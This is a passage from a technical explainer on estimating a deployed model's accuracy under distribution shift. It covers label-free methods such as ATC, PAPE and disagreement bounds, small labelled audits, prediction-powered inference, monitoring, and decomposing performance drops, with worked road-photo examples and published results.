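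If the copies disagree on 350 of 2,000 photos, the estimated error is 17.5%. The method assumes that the copies are calibrated as a group, meaning that when a share h of all such copies would predict class 1 on a group of inputs and the rest class 0, a share h of those inputs belongs to class 1. If so, two copies disagree on a share 2h(1 − h) of the inputs on average, and a single copy is wrong equally often. When both copies make the same mistake, they agree, and the estimate misses it.

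### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts low-confidence inputs instead of averaging confidence:

1. Count the model's errors on labelled development data that it wasn't trained on.
2. Set a threshold so that the number of development examples below it equals the number of errors.
3. Use the share of application inputs below the threshold as the estimated error.

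The score can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy of the class probabilities.

The road-photo model made 75 errors on 1,000 development photos, so the threshold goes just above the 75th lowest confidence. If 340 of 2,000 application photos fall below it, the estimated error is 17% and the estimated accuracy 83%.

The 75 photos below the threshold need not be the 75 errors. Perhaps 45 of them are errors and 30 are correct, while another 30 errors lie above the threshold. The total is right because the 30 correct photos below offset the 30 errors above. ATC assumes that these two groups remain equal in the application:

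estimated error − true error = share that is below and right − share that is above and wrong

Suppose that the model is wrong on 200 of the 340 low-confidence application photos. If it is also wrong on 150 photos above the threshold, the true error is 350 in 2,000, or 17.5%, and the estimate of 17% is only half a point too low. If it is instead wrong on 350 photos above the threshold, because it is confidently wrong in fog, the true error is 27.5% but the estimate is still 17%.

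Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple case where a classifier relies on two features. The first always indicates the right label, and the second usually does. Only the second feature's reliability changes in the application. All the errors and all the examples below the threshold come from inputs where the second feature indicates the wrong label, so as such inputs become more common, the error rate and the share of examples below the threshold rise in the same proportion. If the first feature's range also narrows, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

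### Results from 2022

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text models after temperature scaling. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points for some of their tests, using the entropy version of ATC. Entity-13 and Nonliving-26 use broad image classes made up of several subtypes, as the class "dog" contains many breeds. In the tests on new subtypes, the application data contain subtypes that were absent from the development data.

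| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Weighting on confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
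| Entity-13, familiar subtypes | 10.9 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

ATC's estimates were off by about 1 to 5 points on ImageNet and on three of the four WILDS datasets tested, but by 7 to 18 points on the four datasets with new subtypes, where it still did better than the other methods. Calibration usually helped, although on corrupted ImageNet photos it raised the error of the entropy version from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

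Garg and colleagues had no information about what had shifted, so they weighted the development data using only the model's confidence. The weighting column therefore doesn't show how well Mandoline works with informative slices.

Labelled examples of one kind of shift also gave limited help with another. For Living-17, a dataset of the same kind as Entity-13, the researchers used labelled shifts among familiar subtypes to fit a line that predicts true accuracy from difference of confidences. On new subtypes, the line reduced the method's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without this fitting.

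### Recalibrating for the application: PAPE

Confidence can be misleading even under covariate shift. Suppose the road-photo model is calibrated in development, with 95% confidence on every day photo and 70% on every night photo, foggy or not. When foggy nights become more common, night accuracy falls to 60% but confidence stays at 70%. With equal numbers of day and night photos, the accuracy estimate from average confidence is 82.5%, but true accuracy is 77.5%.

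Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE). It is designed for yes-or-no models on tables of records and works as follows:

1. Estimate importance weights with a classifier that separates the two datasets.
2. Use the weighted development labels to fit a new mapping from the model's score to the probability of a positive label.
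3. Apply the mapping to the application scores, and calculate the expected performance.

The same idea works for the photos. The development set has 80 clear night photos, 60 classified correctly, and 20 foggy ones, 10 classified correctly. If each clear photo has a weight of 2.5 and each foggy one a weight of 15, the correct photos have a total weight of 300 out of 500, so the new confidence for night photos is 60%. Averaging this with 95% for day photos gives the right answer, 77.5%.

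PAPE can also estimate metrics other than accuracy. If the model predicts "yes" for ten patients, and their recalibrated probabilities add up to 7.2, the expected counts are 7.2 true positives and 2.8 false positives. Doing the same for the "no" predictions completes the confusion matrix, from which the developer can calculate precision, recall or F1. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the average calibration error that remains in the application, but a developer can't measure that error without labels.

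The evaluation of PAPE used US census data from 50 states, with five prediction tasks and five types of model. Each model was trained on 2015 data, and the estimators were fitted on 2016 data and tested on groups of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, 959 dataset-model combinations and 36,557 groups remained. The table gives the average error in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical random variation in the metric between groups of 2,000.

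| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE did best on all three metrics, but its lead in accuracy was small. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so PAPE's average error would be about 0.87 points, compared with 0.93 for importance weighting and 1.45 for assuming no change. Even a perfect forecast would have an error of about 0.8 standard errors, because accuracy varies randomly between groups. PAPE's advantage was larger when performance had changed a lot. For changes of up to two standard errors, the researchers considered assuming no change to be accurate enough.

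The comparison left out Mandoline because that method requires the user to choose slices. ATC and difference of confidences were designed to estimate accuracy, so their AUC and F1 results come from adapted versions. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The researchers also used eight TableShift datasets, whose shifts aren't necessarily covariate shifts. PAPE again did best. Its error in estimating accuracy was 1.52 standard errors, compared with 1.59 for importance weighting and 2.11 for assuming no change. However, the researchers fitted the estimators partly on labelled data from the new domains, which a developer at this stage wouldn't have. PAPE also has the same limits as importance weighting.

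### Precision and recall on chest X-rays

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) extended ATC to the full confusion matrix in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They set one threshold for positive predictions and another for negative ones. If 80% of the positive predictions were right in development, for instance, they set the first threshold so that 80% of those predictions lie above it. The share of positive predictions above that threshold in the application is then the estimated precision.

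They trained models to detect three conditions on each of three large X-ray collections, then tested each model on the other two collections. The two-threshold method estimated accuracy with an average error of 2.8 points, compared with 6.4 for ordinary ATC. Its errors were 10 points for recall and 15 for precision. An error of 15 points in precision could seriously mislead a hospital about how many of its alerts are false, although the paper's abstract describes the estimates as reliable. Estimates from average confidence were off by 48 points for precision and were almost as far off on new images from the original collection. The models were poorly calibrated and were not recalibrated for the main comparison.

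One simulation added white bars to the images so that the bars usually indicated fluid around the lungs. As the bars became misleading more often, accuracy fell by more than the estimates did. Another simulation varied the share of patients with the condition from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the full collection. The two-threshold method tracked changes in accuracy, precision and F1 better than ordinary ATC but still had large errors. The flu model has the same problem in an outbreak, when more patients have flu.

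### Adding information beyond confidence

A second model trained on different data may catch mistakes that the first makes confidently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP or a similar general model, SigLIP, in a method called fused reference alignment prediction (FRAP):

1. Convert the general model's similarity scores for each image and class name into probabilities. Choose the temperature that makes them most like the tested model's probabilities on the application images.
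2. Average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score each image by multiplying the tested model's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adding the results.
4. Set a threshold on these scores as in ATC.

Suppose the tested model gives a photo a 90% chance of showing a truck and a 10% chance of showing a bus. If the general model gives 80% to truck, the score is 0.78. If it gives 80% to bus, the score drops to 0.56. The photo is then more likely to fall below the threshold, even though the tested model is just as confident.

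Across 18 groups of image tests, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with about 8.5 for ATC. A thresholded version of confidence optimal transport, which compares the predicted probabilities with the class shares in the development data, had an error of 6.7. FRAP with CLIP did best in six of the 18 groups. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence.

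FRAP's average error was still only 8.1 points with random answers in place of CLIP's, so the thresholding step accounts for much of its accuracy and CLIP's answers for a smaller part. Simply treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an error of 10.3 points.

The spread of predictions across classes can also be a warning sign. A model that confidently labels nearly every photo "truck" may be failing, although photos from a truck depot would produce the same result. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 signals from the predicted probabilities. The nuclear norm performed best overall. It is the sum of the singular values of the table of probabilities, and it is high when predictions are both confident and varied.

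For one network on corrupted ImageNet photos, ATC explained 41% of the variation in accuracy and the nuclear norm explained 97%. Across 45 models on the Camelyon17 tumour images, the rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.11 for ATC and 0.77 for the nuclear norm. These figures measure correlation, not estimation error. To convert a nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, a developer needs to fit a line on labelled shifted datasets, such as artificially corrupted versions of the development images. The nuclear norm becomes unreliable when some classes are much more common than others.

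### An upper limit from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier methods usually overestimate accuracy, and do so by more as true accuracy falls. They propose an upper limit on the error instead. The developer trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on development inputs and disagree with it on application inputs. Apart from sampling error, the limit is:

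application error ≤ development error + (disagreement with the critic in application − disagreement with the critic in development)

The actual rise in error is the term in brackets with the true labels in place of the critic. The limit therefore holds if the model's disagreement with the critic rises at least as much as its disagreement with the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear critic on the network's features or class scores, and argue that the true labels are unlikely to be worse for the model than a classifier trained to disagree with it.

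Suppose the road-photo model's critic disagrees with it on 2% of 10,000 development photos and 20% of 10,000 application photos. Adding the 18-point difference to a development error of 7.5% gives a limit of 25.5%, and a sampling margin of 2.7 points at 95% confidence raises it to 28.2%. Unlike the bound from domain adaptation theory, this limit concerns only the tested model, and a developer can calculate it without application labels.

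On 11 image datasets, the true error was within the limit in 99% of cases when the critic used the class scores. ATC's predicted error was at least as high as the true error in only 29% of cases. This caution made the average estimation error larger, at 14.9 points compared with 6.7 for ATC. These results exclude models trained to make development and application features indistinguishable. For those models, the true error was within the limit in only 75% of cases, because such training also makes it hard for a critic to find disagreement. When the critic used the full features instead, the true error was within the limit in 100% of cases, but the average estimation error rose from 9.5 to 19.2 points.

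### Signals of correctness in generated code

Language models can judge their own programs, which could let a developer estimate how many work without running tests. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this idea on two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether each one was correct. The researchers compared the probability of "yes" with several other signals, including probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

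AUC measured how well each signal ranked correct programs above incorrect ones. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe scored 0.88 on the programming language it was trained on and 0.79 on others, while the probability of "yes" scored 0.76 in both cases. For gpt-oss, the probe fell from 0.86 to 0.69, the same as the probability of "yes". The signals were mainly good at recognising hard problems. Among programs for the same problem in a new language, AUC was only 0.58 to 0.64.

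Predicting whether the model's own verdict was right was harder. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on the programming puzzles in LiveCodeBench did no better than guessing on the more practical tasks in BigCodeBench (AUC 0.48). A probe restricted to the part of the activations that controls the verdict performed better across languages for Qwen3-Coder, but it didn't transfer reliably between benchmarks.

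A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the pass rate. The share of its own programs that a model accepts can be close to the pass rate on one benchmark and far above it on another. In one set of test problems, Qwen3-Coder accepted 58% of its LiveCodeBench programs, and 55% passed the tests. On BigCodeBench, it accepted 72%, but only 40% passed.

### When two estimates agree

A confidence-based estimate is worth comparing with one from weighting on slices, because a difference gives the developer something to investigate. For example, if weighting on night gives 82.5% and ATC gives 76%, the low-confidence photos may show fog or another property that has no slice yet. The estimates could also differ because the model's calibration has changed, so the lower one isn't necessarily right.

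If the two estimates agree, some mistakes are less likely, such as a badly fitted weight or a missing slice that affects confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence if the slices are based on the model's confidence or entropy, since both estimates then depend on the same information. Even with separate information, both rely on the assumption that what the developer learned about errors in development still applies in use.

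New kinds of input can make both estimates wrong in the same way. Suppose 40% of the application photos are ordinary day photos, 40% are night photos and 20% are daytime photos of snow, which never appeared in development. The model has 95% confidence on the snow photos, as on other day photos, but is right on only 40% of them. Weighting on day and night treats the snow photos as ordinary day photos and gives an estimated accuracy of 85%. Average confidence is also 85%, but true accuracy is 74%. A developer who suspects new kinds of input should therefore check high-confidence photos as well as low-confidence ones.

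## Using a small labelled sample from the application

In the snow example, weighting and average confidence both gave an estimate of 85%, but the true accuracy was 74%. Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen application photos. About 80 of these will show snow, whether or not the developer thought of snow beforehand. The model's accuracy on all 400 will be close to 74%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

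### How precise a random audit is

If a model has accuracy a in the application, an audit of n random examples has this standard error:

√(a(1 − a)/n)

With accuracy near 90% and 400 labels, the standard error is √(0.09/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The formula holds under covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture of them, as long as the examples are a random sample of the application data and their labels are right. The table gives the precision of the estimate, in percentage points, for a model with 90% accuracy.

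| Labels | Standard error | 95% margin | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 900 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 3,600 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The last column can be compared with the errors of the label-free methods. Average thresholded confidence was off by 0.8 to 18.3 points, depending on the shift, Mandoline was off by 3.6 between two language datasets, and entropic projection alignment was off by 5.5 on census data. An audit of 400 examples has an average error of at most 2 points whatever the model's accuracy, so it would typically have done better, except on the shifts where average thresholded confidence was most accurate. The developer can also calculate the audit's margin of error from the audit itself, but can't know the error of a label-free estimate without labels.

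A random audit gives much less precise estimates for rare cases. About 6.6% of the Michigan hospitalizations involved sepsis, so an audit of 400 would include about 27 such patients. The Epic model caught a third of the sepsis cases there, and an estimate of that share from 27 patients would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

### When labels are late, costly or impossible to get

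*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of all three problems. A court that uses a model to predict reoffending has to wait years for the outcomes. Some labels need scarce experts. If a specialist takes 15 minutes per chart, labelling 400 charts takes 100 hours. In healthcare, nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

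Using the model can also change the outcome or prevent it from being observed. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, an audit will count a useful alert as a false alarm. Running the model at first without showing clinicians its scores avoids this. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants that its model would reject, which costs money but lets the lender observe outcomes it would otherwise never see.

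### Prediction-powered inference

A cheap automatic judge, such as a second model, can make a small number of labels go further. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a language model's verdicts, taken as they are, generally give a biased estimate of accuracy. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the human labels to measure that bias and subtract it:

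estimate = (1/N) Σ g(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − g(xᵢ))

Here g is the judge's verdict on the model's answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and Y is the human verdict. The judge grades N unlabelled examples x′ⱼ and the n labelled ones xᵢ. The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator, but all the data come from the application, so it needs no importance weights.

Suppose staff check 400 random answers from a company's support chatbot and find that 360 are right, or 90%. A judge accepts 372 of the same answers, or 93%, which is 3 points too high. It also accepts 92% of 20,000 other answers, so the chatbot's estimated accuracy on those is 92 − 3 = 89%.

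The standard error is:

√(variance of (Y − g)/n + variance of g/N)

The judge disagreed with the staff on 16 of the 400 answers, accepting 14 wrong ones and rejecting 2 right ones. For binary verdicts, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the residual variance as the rate of disagreement minus the squared bias. This is 0.04 − 0.03², or about 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the human verdicts alone. The standard error is then √(0.04/400), or 1.0 point, and sampling error from the 20,000 unlabelled answers adds almost nothing to it. Matching this with human verdicts alone would take 900 labelled answers. With only 2,000 unlabelled answers, the standard error would be about 1.2 points.

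A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If it disagreed with staff on 15% of answers, with errors equally common in both directions, the standard error would be 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 without the judge. The usual remedy is to multiply g by a factor λ in both places it appears. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes its variance no higher than that of the labels alone. Setting λ to 0 gives the plain audit. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues suggest λ = ½ as a cautious choice in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026). If the judge's verdicts vary about as much as the true ones, λ = 1 reduces the variance when the correlation between them is above 0.5, and λ = ½ reduces it when the correlation is above 0.25.

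*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the judge must be independent of the labelled sample. If an engineer adjusts the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 400 human verdicts, it will look more accurate on those answers than it is on the other 20,000, and the correction will be too small. A correction measured on one chatbot may also be wrong for another, because the judge may be more lenient towards one of them. Comparing two chatbots therefore requires human labels for both.

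### When the labelled examples are not typical

The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, but often they don't. For instance, a social media company might label only comments from accounts with many followers. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to such cases and shows that the developer must first decide which population the estimate should describe.

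Suppose there are 10,000 application photos, half of them taken at night, and the model is right on 95% of day photos and 70% of night photos. The team randomly picks photos to label, choosing each night photo with a probability of 10% and each day photo with a probability of 2%, which gives about 500 night labels and 100 day labels.

| Population | Weight of a labelled night photo | Weight of a labelled day photo | Accuracy |
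|---|---|---|---|
| All application photos | 10 | 50 | 82.5% |
| Photos without a label | 9 | 49 | 83.0% |
| Photos with a label | 1 | 1 | 74.2% |

If π(x) is the probability that an example with input x gets a label, each labelled example is weighted by 1/π(x) to represent the whole population, or by (1 − π(x))/π(x) to represent only the unlabelled part. The estimator first calculates the metric from the weighted human labels. It then calculates the metric from the automatic predictions on the whole target population, subtracts the same metric calculated from the automatic predictions on the weighted labelled sample, and adds a multiple of this difference to the first estimate.

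The developer usually wants the accuracy on all application photos. But if the labelled examples come from old development data and the unlabelled ones come from the application, application performance is the accuracy on the unlabelled examples. The weights are then proportional to the density ratio.

As with selective labels, Zou and colleagues assume that every kind of input has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of being labelled, and that among examples with the same input, whether an example is labelled is unrelated to what its label is. An audit meets the second condition by design if its selection probabilities depend only on recorded inputs. For old development labels, the second condition amounts to assuming covariate shift. The simplest version of the method also requires known labelling probabilities. Another version works with estimated probabilities but needs a sufficiently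 accurate model of which examples get labelled.

The method works for the true positive rate, the false positive rate and AUC as well as for averages. To test it, the researchers measured how well a wine's density distinguishes red wine from white, using labels for 20% to 30% of about 4,500 wines. Adding predictions from a model based on all the recorded features cut the standard error of the true positive rate from 2.6 to 1.2 points, about what labelling every wine would give. That model was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.996, so the gain should be smaller in most applications.

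A model's own probabilities can sometimes act as the judge. Zou and colleagues show that using these probabilities can reduce the variance of the model's estimated true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC. It can't help with mean squared error, because comparing the model's predictions with themselves gives an error of zero on every example, so the correction vanishes. For the same reason, a judge that repeats the model's answers can't help estimate accuracy.

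### Choosing which examples to label

Stratified sampling divides the application data into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. With 400 labels for the photos above, a simple random sample estimates accuracy with a standard error of 1.9 points. Taking exactly 200 day and 200 night photos reduces this to 1.8. The best split, 129 day and 271 night photos, puts more labels where the model's results vary most. It gives a standard error of 1.7 points, about the same as a simple random sample of 500 photos.

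The developer must then weight each stratum by its share of the application's photos. The plain average over those 400 photos would be 78.1%, which is 4.4 points too low, because night photos make up two thirds of the labelled sample but only half of the photos in the application.

Stratifying by the model's confidence could reduce the labelling needed by more than stratifying by time of day, if confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Stratifying also helps when the outcome is rare. Reviewing more of the patients with high sepsis scores would find more sepsis cases, but the audit must still include patients with low scores, because the cases the model missed are among them.

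Active testing chooses examples one at a time, and a second model can update its guesses about where the errors are after each label. *Active Testing* (2021) and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) both warn that the plain average of the results is biased. Each choice must be random, with a known probability, so that a weight can correct for it. If the pool has N examples, the budget is M labels, and the m-th choice had probability q, its loss gets this weight:

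1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

If every remaining example was equally likely to be selected, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. In a pool of 10,000 photos with a budget of 400 labels, a photo with a tenth of that chance of selection gets a weight of about 10. Labelling only the photos with the least confident predictions would make this correction impossible, because the others would have no chance of selection.

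The weights can also make active testing worse than a random audit. If the model is confidently wrong about photos taken in fog, active testing will rarely choose them, and each one it does choose will have a large weight. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix in some uniform sampling so that no example's probability gets too close to zero. They found that, with a budget of 500 labels, random sampling beat ordinary active testing on two image datasets, probably because the second model was poor at predicting the losses.

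Their own method combines active testing with prediction-powered inference. It calculates each example's loss as if its automatic label were right, then selects the examples whose true loss probably differs most from that value. Over 1,000 trials per dataset, it generally had a lower median squared error than random sampling and ordinary active testing on four tabular datasets and the two image datasets. The exception was one setting of λ on one image dataset, where it only matched random sampling.

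### Repeating the audit

Performance can change after an audit, so a developer may want to repeat the audit every month. But if each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) solves this with confidence limits that hold for all months at once. Its monitor raises an alarm only when the lower limit on the average loss since release exceeds the upper limit on the original loss by more than a set tolerance.

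*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic judge, which can narrow the limits and trigger a justified alarm sooner. The total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level for any kind of shift, if each month has a random labelled sample. Because the monitor tracks the average since release, it can be slow to detect a sudden failure. After 20 good months, a month with an error rate 10 percentage points higher raises the average by about half a point.

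### The suitability filter

A buyer may need a decision more than an estimate, such as whether the model's accuracy on the buyer's data is within 5 points of its accuracy on the vendor's test data. The suitability filter makes this decision from unlabelled data, and a small labelled sample can correct it:

1. Calculate 12 signals from the model's outputs, such as its confidence, its entropy and the gap between its two highest class scores.
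2. On separate labelled development data, fit a logistic regression that uses these signals to predict whether the model is right.
3. Average the predicted chance of being right over the test data and over the user's data.
4. Test the hypothesis that the user's average is lower by more than the margin m. If the test rejects this, return "suitable"; otherwise return "inconclusive".

The model is approved only if the labelled sample provides enough evidence that it is sufficiently accurate. If there is too little data to show this, the result is "inconclusive", which is not evidence that accuracy has fallen.

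The chance of wrongly returning "suitable" is at most the chosen significance level, for example 5%, if the predicted chances are right on average for both datasets. The test also treats the two samples as independent and normally distributed. Since calibration may not carry over to the user's data, Pouget and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of that data from time to time and adjusting the margin:

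m′ = m + (overestimate on test data) − (overestimate on user's data)

If the regression overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test data and by 4 points on the user's data, a real drop of 5 points appears as an estimated drop of 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points. A margin of 5 therefore becomes a margin of 2 on the estimated drop.

Prediction-powered inference makes the same correction, subtracting the overestimate measured on a labelled sample. The filter's guarantee assumes the overestimate is known, but an estimate from a few hundred labels could easily be off by a point or more. A developer can account for that error by using the labels to calculate a prediction-powered confidence interval instead.

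The researchers tested the filter on three WILDS datasets with a margin of zero and without the labelled correction. RxRx1 contains images of cells with different genetic changes.

| User's data | Correct decisions | Unsuitable cases wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, familiar distribution | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| FMoW, shifted | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| RxRx1, familiar distribution | 100% | 0% |
| RxRx1, shifted | 97.5% | 3.1% |
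| CivilComments, familiar distribution | 93.3% | 0.2% |

On the FMoW satellite images, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. That result comes from about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 tests, but all the tests reused 46 user datasets and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and say it does not address label shift. The filter could approve the flu model at a clinic where the model's predictions look normal but its errors have increased.

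### Audited conformal prediction

An acceptable average can hide a group of inputs on which the model is unreliable. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use a small labelled sample to find such inputs and give less definite answers for them. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. For two classes, it works as follows:

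1. Split the labelled application sample at random into two parts.
2. On one part, train an audit model to predict whether the old model is right, using the input and signals such as the old model's confidence.
3. Turn the audit model's output into class probabilities. If the old model predicts a tumour and the audit model gives it a 70% chance of being right, a tumour gets 70% and no tumour gets 30%.
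4. On the other part, score how unusual each true label is under these probabilities. With 200 examples and a 90% target, set the threshold at the 181st lowest score.
5. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The 90% guarantee holds for any shift between development and application, even if the audit model is poor. It requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, so it can fail if the distribution shifts again. The guarantee is also only an average over inputs, so if 10% of the images come from a new hospital, the sets could be wrong for all of them and still meet the target.

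A stricter version groups the inputs by the audit model's output, for example above and below 0.7, and guarantees 90% within each group. The guarantee is weaker for groups defined by the old model's true reliability, because the audit model puts some inputs in the wrong group. If it misplaces 5% of all inputs, the guarantee for a group with a quarter of the data falls from 90% to 68%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the Camelyon17 tumour images. They trained the old model at one hospital and used a mix of 90% images from that hospital and 10% from another as the application data, with 200 to 2,000 labels. Every method they compared reached 90% coverage overall. On the images where the old model was least reliable, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of 90% coverage, while the audited versions did better with sets of similar size. Retraining the old model on the new labels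 gave larger sets that didn't distinguish easy images from hard ones. They estimated reliability from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, so the division into easy and hard images is approximate.

The method is weakest when labels are very scarce, because it has to split them. The developer also has to split the labels when using the audit model as the judge in prediction-powered inference. For example, the developer might have 400 labels and an old model that is 90% accurate, and use half the labels to train the audit model and half for the correction. This improves on a plain audit of all 400 only if the residual variance is below 0.045, which means the audit model must explain more than half of the variation in whether the old model is right.

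## Finding out why performance fell

Suppose the road-photo model was right on 92.5% of photos in development but is now right on 77.5% of a labelled sample from the application. The sample shows how far accuracy fell but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. If the cameras are taking more night photos, the developer can reweight the development data to forecast accuracy and retrain the model. If the model makes more mistakes on the same kinds of photo, the old labels are unreliable, and the developer needs new labels or a feature that accounts for the change. If a faulty camera is sending damaged files, the camera needs repair.

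### Splitting the drop into three parts

Cai and colleagues developed distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), which separates the effect on performance of changes in the inputs from that of changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. It requires labelled examples from both the development and application data, but the application sample doesn't have to be large enough to train a new model.

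A developer can compare the model's old and new error rates on a kind of input only if that kind occurs in both datasets. DISDE therefore defines a shared distribution S, in which an input is common only if it is common in both development and the application:

s(x) is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x in development, and R_Q(x) its average loss on the same input in the application. DISDE splits the change from development loss to application loss into three steps. It changes the input distribution from P to S, then the average loss on each input from R_P to R_Q, then the input distribution from S to Q.

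| Part of the drop | Calculation | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but harder inputs | average of R_P over S − average of R_P over P | Reweight the existing data |
| Changed label relation | average of (R_Q − R_P) over S | Collect new labels or new features |
| Inputs rarer in development | average of R_Q over Q − average of R_Q over S | Collect and label more of these inputs |

In the photo example, the share of night photos has risen from 10% to 50%, and the error rate at night has risen from 30% to 40%. The daytime error rate is still 5%. The formula for s(x) gives 0.321 for day photos and 0.083 for night photos, so night photos make up 20.6% of the shared distribution.

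| Inputs | Error rates | Night share | Overall error | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Development | 10% | 7.5% | |
| Shared | Development | 20.6% | 10.1% | 2.6 |
| Shared | Application | 20.6% | 12.2% | 2.1 |
| Application | Application | 50% | 22.5% | 10.3 |

Importance weighting would have forecast an error of 17.5%, because it gives night photos their share in the application but keeps their error rate from development. That forecast is 5 points too low. DISDE attributes only 2.1 of those points to the changed label relation, because it measures this change on the shared distribution, where only a fifth of the photos are night photos. It counts the other 2.9 points under "inputs rarer in development", since it calculates that term with the application's error rates. A small figure for the changed label relation therefore doesn't mean that the importance-weighted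 forecast was nearly right.

### Weights from a domain classifier

DISDE can't sample from the shared distribution directly, so it weights the development and application examples instead. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an input came from the application, as in density-ratio estimation. Each development example is weighted by this probability, and each application example by one minus this probability. For each set, dividing the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights gives one of the two middle rows of the table above.

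With samples of equal size, the classifier gives night photos an 83.3% probability of coming from the application sample and day photos 35.7%. Weighting the development photos by these probabilities makes 20.6% of them night photos. Weighting the application photos by the probability that they came from the development sample, 16.7% for night and 64.3% for day, gives the same share. A correction to the weights handles samples of different sizes. Unlike density ratios, these weights can't exceed one.

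Finding the cause can take more labels than measuring the drop. With 1,000 labelled development photos and 400 from the application, the 15-point rise in error has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is clearly real. The 2.1 points attributed to the changed label relation have a standard error of about 1.8, so they could easily be due to chance. Even unlimited application labels would only reduce that standard error to 1.1 points, because the development set has just 100 night photos.

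DISDE also requires some overlap and works only for metrics that are averages over examples, which excludes F1. Cai and colleagues found that other definitions of the shared distribution led to much the same conclusions.

### Employment and satellite images

The employment model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in how employment depends on the inputs, 0.8 to familiar but harder inputs, and 1.4 to inputs that were rarer in development, with standard errors between 0.7 and 1.0 points. The researchers had created this shift by leaving out education, which affects employment and is generally higher in Maryland. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

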